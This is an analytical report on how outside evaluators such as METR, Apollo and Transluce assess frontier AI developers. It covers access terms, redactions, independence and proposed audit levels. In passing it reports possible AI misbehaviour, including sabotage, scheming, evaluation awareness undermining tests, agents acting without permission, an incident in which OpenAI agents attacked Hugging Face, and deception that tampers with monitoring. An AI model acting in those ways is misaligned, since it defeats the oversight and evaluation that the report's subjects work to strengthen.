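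Outside opinion of Anthropic has also improved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits it with "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. Anthropic still sees gaps in the field's methods, and argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how models behave in longer conversations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

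These statements suggest that the criticism from 2025 no longer fully applies. But a developer's principles don't show how well it carried out a particular test, and outsiders can rarely confirm that from their own scores. If METR had matched Anthropic's 0.21 on RE-Bench, both teams might still have missed the set-up that produces 0.51.

To confirm that a method was adequate, outsiders have to examine the method itself. They would need to know which scaffolds the developer tried, how much it spent and whether scores were still rising when it stopped. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can add "methodological independence". Its guidance also says that external evaluators can help confirm that internal tests are effective measures of the relevant capabilities.

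Companies' commitments to external vetting may be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for third-party vetting of its test protocols. The company planned to seek outside input "as deemed appropriate". The assessment recommends making outside input mandatory and having third parties validate the protocols instead of only supplying information.

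## Reviewing the developer's evidence and working inside the company

Outsiders can examine a developer's methods by reading the evidence behind its safety claims or by working inside the company. Neither requires a budget as large as the developer's. A reviewer can use results from tests it could never have afforded to run, but has to trust that the developer ran them well.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

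In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sets out its evidence. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of these reports. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questions the methodology of the August 2026 report but affirms that the risk is low. This seems to refer to METR's review of 20 October.

| Review published | Subject | Non-public evidence METR saw | METR's conclusion |
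|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk is very low |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, written answers | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate |
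| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | – | Questioned the methodology, affirmed low risk |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research at Anthropic | Scores of unreleased models, training data, staff interviews | Progress had roughly doubled in pace |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, far longer than METR usually has to test a model before release. Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the version it planned to publish, so METR could see exactly what the public version left out. The cuts were small and covered training methods, data filtering, differences between models, and internal research. METR found them justified on balance because the details could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

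METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assurances, similar to the one it had used for GPT-5. One item covered whether METR's access and information were enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. METR asked Anthropic to share the answers with Anthropic employees, who might have noticed a false one. METR couldn't publish the answers.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can know only a small part of what the checklist covered.

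METR learned more by asking written questions. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure can make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, which it hadn't noticed before. It then revised parts of its report.

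METR also found a gap in Anthropic's elicitation without running a test. It thought Opus 4 could plausibly complete hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. Anthropic had published no results from such scaffolds. METR considered them impractical and didn't think they would make the model a sabotage risk. A reviewer can identify a missing test this way, but someone still has to run it to learn the score.

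For the March 2026 review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests, and mentioned minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks without a major incident.

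### The survey behind the claim on automated research

The May 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

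This is a question about elicitation, since it asks staff to guess what the model could do after three more months of work on the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would have chosen the same answer.
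- Five employees first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but didn't do the same for staff whose answers were reassuring.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's report counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.
- The survey referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged staff towards low estimates.
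- METR's earlier experiments had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their own work.

METR also objected to the argument itself. AI that can't fully automate research could still greatly speed it up, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people choose the direction, and Anthropic had not ruled this out.

METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate a field of research, as did months of public use without credible reports of the model doing so.

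METR found these flaws without using any computing power, but it needed the survey questions and details of the follow-up, which Anthropic hadn't published. The review is therefore good evidence that information can sometimes make up for a shortage of computing power.

But METR's agreement depended partly on the three months of public use before it published this review. A reviewer working before the release would have had no record of public use, and a model that a company uses only internally never has one.

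The agreement also gave Anthropic a general veto over publication of METR's review and the right to redact sensitive information from it. Anthropic used neither. METR told readers that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

### The November 2026 investigation

METR had much more evidence when it examined automated research again. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe AI had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches that pace. Anthropic invited METR to examine its claim about the speedup and gave it access for 11 weeks.

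METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate was a speed-up of about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but said this figure was uncertain.

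The evidence included scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that with only the public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump in an otherwise steady trend. With the internal scores, that explanation no longer held up. An outside tester could have elicited the full capabilities of every public model and still missed the change in the trend. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

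It is less clear whether METR refuted Anthropic's August claim. METR's estimated range includes speed-ups well below 2. It also estimated the pace as of October, when Anthropic had newer models than in August, so the claim could have been correct when Anthropic made it and wrong by October. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

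METR also depended on Anthropic's measurements, since the scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If Anthropic had become better at eliciting its models around October 2025, some of that improvement could look like faster progress. METR reported that staff using the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, but that estimate came from informal polls and interviews. METR had warned in May about relying on such judgments.

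Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning behind the 80% figure, as well as the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a real reason for secrecy, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment about the most important number in the report.

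### Access for the Frontier Risk Report

A review starts from a case the developer has chosen to make. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR instead chose the question itself and asked whether AI agents inside a company could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and wasn't tied to the release of any model.

METR could read the raw chains of thought of the companies' internal models. The companies also provided non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly capabilities were improving. METR could therefore study models that the companies were already using but might never release.

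The process had four stages:

1. METR tested the models and studied the information it had received.
2. It wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement. Some other agreements remained stricter. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post.

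The terms also let a company leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. A company could therefore have read a critical private report and withdrawn without readers ever knowing that it took part. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the cuts were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

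METR acknowledged that it wanted to keep good relationships with the companies, so it objected only to fairly serious redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report probably omits some minor faults that METR saw.

### From short visits to embedded evaluators

Before autumn 2026, outsiders who worked inside these companies usually stayed for days or weeks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then extended this to six. The reviewers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered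 significantly less reliable than human researchers.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies for longer periods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would do this too, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information that is a trade secret can also be essential to judging a model's risks. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

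### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

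METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Accounts differ on how these terms treat sensitive information, which includes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Reuters describes all three as off limits to METR. An earlier version of its story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes them as grounds for redaction. If METR can read the architecture details but can't publish them, it can still use them to reach a conclusion. Without access to them, it might not know that a new design lets the model do some of its reasoning out of sight.

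METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

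SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic was also working on a partnership with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and was talking to others, including Hugging Face.

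METR's terms are broader than in any of its earlier reviews, in which Anthropic decided which documents to send and METR asked questions about them. People working inside the company can come across evidence that nobody thought to send. The 11-week investigation was a separate project that began earlier, so its findings don't show how well the new arrangement works.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

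On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Each organisation's access depends on its task. The details below come mainly from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted by thezvi.

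| Organisation | Task | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour and staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After redaction of confidential details |
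| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, test results, safety documents and staff | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Studying models' internals during training and helping to fix problems | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

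Apollo published the most detailed terms. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that OpenAI once penalised a model for writing about cheating, Apollo could look for evidence of this in the training data. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes it difficult to publish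 anything that only its employees know.

METR can set its own priorities and run its own elicitation experiments within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. The two also hope to agree on a second, broader project.

### Which shortages remain

These arrangements reduce different shortages. OpenAI promised Apollo and Transluce the computing power they need for independent testing, which could remove the problem of rate limits. Four months contain about 85 working days, more than four times the minimum for AL1, the lowest Access Level. But OpenAI's list of what assessors receive doesn't include fine-tuning, and it is unclear from Anthropic's announcement, as reported, whether METR can fine-tune models.

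| Arrangement | Shortages it reduces | Shortages that remain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Information, and compute where METR can use Anthropic's results | No extra model variants to test or fine-tune; the reviews of Opus 4.6 came after its release |
| Frontier Risk Report | Information and model variants | Time, with one month for four companies; fine-tuning not mentioned |
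| METR inside Anthropic | Information and probably model variants | Sensitive categories; compute, fine-tuning and length of stay not specified |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Time, compute and model variants | Information that OpenAI withholds; free contact with staff; fine-tuning |
| METR inside OpenAI | Model variants and information about one training run | Everything outside that run; time and compute depend on the agreement |
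| Transluce inside OpenAI | Compute, model variants and information about alignment tests | Time; information about how test results affect releases, at least until 2027 |
| Goodfire inside OpenAI | Access to model internals | Time, compute and the limits of its access not specified |

An embedded evaluator may also be able to check how the internal team elicits a model, instead of relying on assurances. METR could do this at Anthropic if the relevant records are on the systems it can use.

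### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's terms were narrower than "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

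Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside team. thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the agreements as useful work by credible organisations.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

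OpenAI's defence is reasonable for the individual projects. Apollo doesn't need to read every Slack channel to study whether training rewarded deception, and the training data may be more useful for that. But the lack of industry standards doesn't explain the difference between these terms and Altman's promise. An ordinary employee can usually talk to colleagues without a list of approved names. The first agreements fall short of what Altman promised, though OpenAI could still keep the promise in a later phase.

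Anthropic came closer, giving METR broad access to internal systems and having no veto. Its terms also differ from ordinary employment, at least in what METR can publish and possibly in what METR can see.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Contact between staff and external testers was already a sensitive subject at OpenAI. In early October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

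Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. The researchers said in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

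OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's statement, which refers to a serious breach beyond what the researchers described in their letter. The company didn't say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

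Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. If the researchers leaked trade secrets, a company that gives evaluators inside access had reason to act, but if they were only doing their jobs, OpenAI punished the kind of cooperation that embedded evaluation depends on. Either way, the lack of detail leaves the remaining staff unsure exactly what would get them dismissed.

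OpenAI said many of its researchers already work productively with outside organisations. But a cautious employee might now answer only the question an evaluator asks, without mentioning a related problem. Apollo's terms add to this risk, because an employee who isn't on the approved list can't discuss a concern in depth without OpenAI finding out.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and METR was among the four organisations it announced in November. But Korbak saw the narrow terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

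### Whether six people can cover a company

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic because large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will leave some unread.

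John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for and hopes other companies will adopt it. He argues that outside scrutiny helps a company survive in the long term. He doesn't directly address whether six people are enough. Krell also prefers the arrangement to having no evaluators inside the company, so he and Strand disagree mainly about how much confidence the findings deserve.

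A simple calculation supports Krell's concern. Suppose three documents would each reveal a serious problem, and the team can read 5% of all documents. If it chose which documents to read at random, it would have a 14% chance of finding at least one of the three (1 − 0.95³). Even if it could read 20%, the chance would be 49%.

Real evaluators can search for particular incidents, follow references from one document to another and ask staff where to look, rather than choosing at random. An employee who says "read the report on the March training run" may save them weeks of searching. The size of the team therefore matters less when staff can talk freely than when the company decides whom the team can speak to.

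Six people can also achieve a lot on a narrow question. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI has about 500 working days in total over four months to examine four related claims about whether models work against the company. METR's six-person team at Anthropic has a much broader subject that includes the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. If the team finds nothing in an area, readers need to know how much of that area it examined. Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

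## Independent check or spot audit

Adding evaluators would let METR read more of Anthropic's documents. But Anthropic would still decide whether to give them access, and could still redact parts of what they write. A tester's independence is separate from its resources, and outside testing can have too little of either.

In an independent check, the tester gathers enough of its own evidence to reach a conclusion without relying on the developer. In a spot audit, the tester examines a limited sample of the developer's claims at a single point in time.

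The same test can be an independent check of one claim and a spot audit of another. When CAISI built a working attack on ChatGPT Agent, it could conclude that the product was vulnerable without trusting OpenAI's own tests. For the broader claim that the product was secure, the same work was only a spot audit, because CAISI had examined part of the product for a limited time.

Five questions help to tell the two apart:

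- Who chooses what to test? A developer that sets the questions can steer the tester away from a weak point, even without meaning to.
- Whose evidence does the conclusion rest on? If it rests on the developer's data, it inherits the developer's errors.
- Who decides what the tester can publish? If the developer can block a report, outsiders don't know whether silence is good news.
- Who selects and pays the tester? Someone who hopes for another contract, or for access to the next model, has a reason to be lenient.
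- Can the result delay a release?

The questions about topics and evidence follow from the definitions. Publication, selection and payment affect whether outsiders have reason to believe the conclusion. The power to delay a release doesn't make a conclusion more accurate, but without it a developer can receive a correct warning and release the model anyway.

### Why resources don't guarantee independence

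Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it audited the energy company Enron, which later collapsed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and that the firm ended up auditing work it had helped to design. More staff would not have solved this conflict of interest.

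METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. Neither company could block its conclusions, but METR could still have missed a capability that it lacked the means to elicit.

### Confidentiality and review of drafts

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers publish noncommercial research if they leave out confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date, and any work that the tester produced with that model.

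These terms matter most when a tester finds a dangerous ability. If OpenAI responds by keeping the model for internal use, the finding remains confidential unless OpenAI agrees to its publication, because the model never becomes public.

A second, more generous excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts noncommercial research on the public version of a model. The exemption doesn't cover other versions, so a tester who worked with an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model might still need permission after the launch. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual agreements may differ.

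METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details, because this lets them share more with testers. It called its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol an excellent step forward, though it didn't regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It argued that testers and companies can try out new kinds of evaluation more easily without a formal oversight relationship.

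That is a good argument for a pilot, but it is much weaker if the public or a regulator starts to rely on the results, because METR had no legal guarantee that it could publish all its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies can correct factual errors at set points and the auditor records their objections.

### Payment, selection and voluntary access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the result. That policy rules out paying for a favourable report, but a tester may still expect to lose future work if its report is critical.

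Other industries try to reduce this pressure by limiting how much an auditor earns from one client. According to Brundage and colleagues, the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its fees equally from five AI companies would get 20% from each. It would need at least seven such clients to fall below 15%, and there may not be enough frontier developers for that. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on other kinds of work.

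Someone other than the developer could also pay for the testing, such as an insurer, which has a financial interest in accurate results if it covers the damage a model causes. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic funding is unpredictable and too small. A pool would weaken the link between a company's payment and the report on that company. But the plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund, so the testers' independence would depend heavily on who chose them.

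Developers can also withhold access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it still needs companies to give it their next models. Government institutes don't depend on the companies for money either. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. UK AISI had three days to test Claude Opus 4.6, and a bigger budget would not have given it more time.

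A tester with no right to access could at least draw attention to a refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. This works only if the auditor can publish the refusal.

### What developers and evaluators propose

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions of outside assessment. They differ considerably in how independent they can be:

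| Function | What the outsider does | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning | Spot audit |
| Robustness | Tests the model with methods of its own, or attacks its safeguards | Independent check, given enough time and access |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff to the developer's testing | Neither, because the outsider is working as part of the internal effort |

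When testers can't repeat every test, the Frontier Model Forum says they usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to choose a sample, but repeating the developer's tests can't reveal a dangerous ability that the developer never tested for. Reviewing the developer's methods could reveal such a gap, though the Forum notes that a review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

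The Forum says that developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply, and that outside assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it. A spot audit is often enough for that purpose, but not for someone who doubts the developer's own work and wants a second opinion.

OpenAI also describes three forms of outside work. In independent evaluations, outside teams use their own methods to assess a capability. In methodology reviews, they examine how OpenAI tests its models. In the third form, experts try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys. This is close to what the Forum calls supplementation.

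OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for such large training experiments. It hopes to use the same approach in other cases where it isn't practical for outsiders to run the tests. The shortage of resources also makes the check less independent, because testers who can't run their own experiment review the developer's instead. OpenAI could avoid this by lending them computing power and letting them design the training runs.

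In its later playbook, from May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to make their results interpretable by stating which claim they tested, the exact system and safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as cheating. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents these disclosures as a basis for common standards.

Readers would learn much more from reports written this way. But all these items concern the method, so a report could include every one of them even if the developer had chosen the question, paid the tester and approved the text.

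The AEF-1 standard covers some of what the playbook leaves out. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group founded in December 2025 whose members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and says METR staff contributed to it.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also calls for payment that doesn't depend on the result and freedom for testers to choose their methods. SecureBio says all its assessments follow principles that expand on the standard.

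AEF-1 has two weaknesses as a safeguard. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and because evaluators adopted the standard themselves, it can't force a developer to offer suitable terms. An evaluator can refuse worse terms, but it risks losing access while the developer looks for someone less demanding.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. These levels cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, whereas the Access Levels AL1 to AL3 do not.

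| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with chain of thought and classifiers on or off; some internal information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff from several teams | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
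| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

In their estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon. They also estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

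Independence requirements become stricter as access increases. An AAL-1 auditor must make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, auditors also need several sources of revenue and must wait before moving between an AI company and an audit role. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the audited company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of current practice. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest examples. Most testing fell below that level because most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users get. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

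AAL-1 is a spot audit by the definitions above, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests and checking that the model it examined is the one in use. This can amount to an independent check on a specific claim, such as that the company followed its own release procedure. But the auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

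METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which came after these estimates, had some features of AAL-2. But METR relied on Anthropic's own benchmark scores, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would reproduce some of them.

Another reason Brundage and colleagues give for auditing the whole company is that an auditor can be right about one system and still give a misleading picture of the company. A company may control its flagship product well while its staff use an internal model with far broader permissions. It may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit. More time and tokens for testing the flagship would not reveal either problem.

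*Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could benefit from greater demand for audits. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends. It matters less for the paper's account of what each level would miss, because that account is unflattering to the testing these organisations have done so far.

### Where accounting and banking differ

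The names of the lower levels come from accounting. An accountant who gives limited assurance reports that nothing came up to suggest the accounts are wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work, enough for the accountant to say that the accounts are right in all important respects, though not to guarantee it.

Brundage and colleagues word their sample conclusions similarly. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding "no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that the company's capability results are reproducible.

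The comparison with accounting fails in several respects. AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria as detailed as the rules accountants check accounts against. A well-chosen sample of invoices can represent the rest, but an auditor who tries a hundred prompts without success learns much less about what a determined attacker will find with the next thousand. Annual accounts also cover a period that has ended, whereas a developer can change a model's tools or safeguards within days of an audit.

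Financial auditors have a weak record of detecting fraud and don't promise to detect it, although the public often believes that an audit rules it out. After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and its inspectors have repeatedly criticised audits that were little more than box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, but this history suggests that it would not be enough unless auditors also exercised their own judgment.

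Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners fails because bank examiners work for a regulator. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish its findings and try to persuade the company.

METR's position is better for the public in one respect, because METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, while bank examiners generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. The right to publish also matters much more for METR than for an examiner, since a bank regulator can act on a confidential finding and METR has no comparable power.

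### What the law adds

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, either to judge compliance when a developer's documents aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under the Act's timetable, this power applies from 2 August 2026.

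The Commission doesn't need a developer's invitation to evaluate a model, and it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so an evaluation might not begin until the public has the model. The Commission's experts would also have to elicit the model's abilities themselves, and would face the same technical difficulties as other external testers.

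Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept independent external evaluation, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026. The commitment makes outside testing depend less on developers' goodwill, but the exception could matter while qualified evaluators are so scarce.

Illinois plans to require annual audits from 2028. A fixed schedule would stop a developer from skipping the audit in a bad year. But developers release models more than once a year, so an annual audit could easily miss the period before a release. The audit's independence would also depend on who selects and pays the auditor.

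### Three arrangements compared

The table applies the five criteria to a typical one-week API test, to METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports before autumn 2026, and to METR's team inside Anthropic.

| | One-week API test | Document review | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
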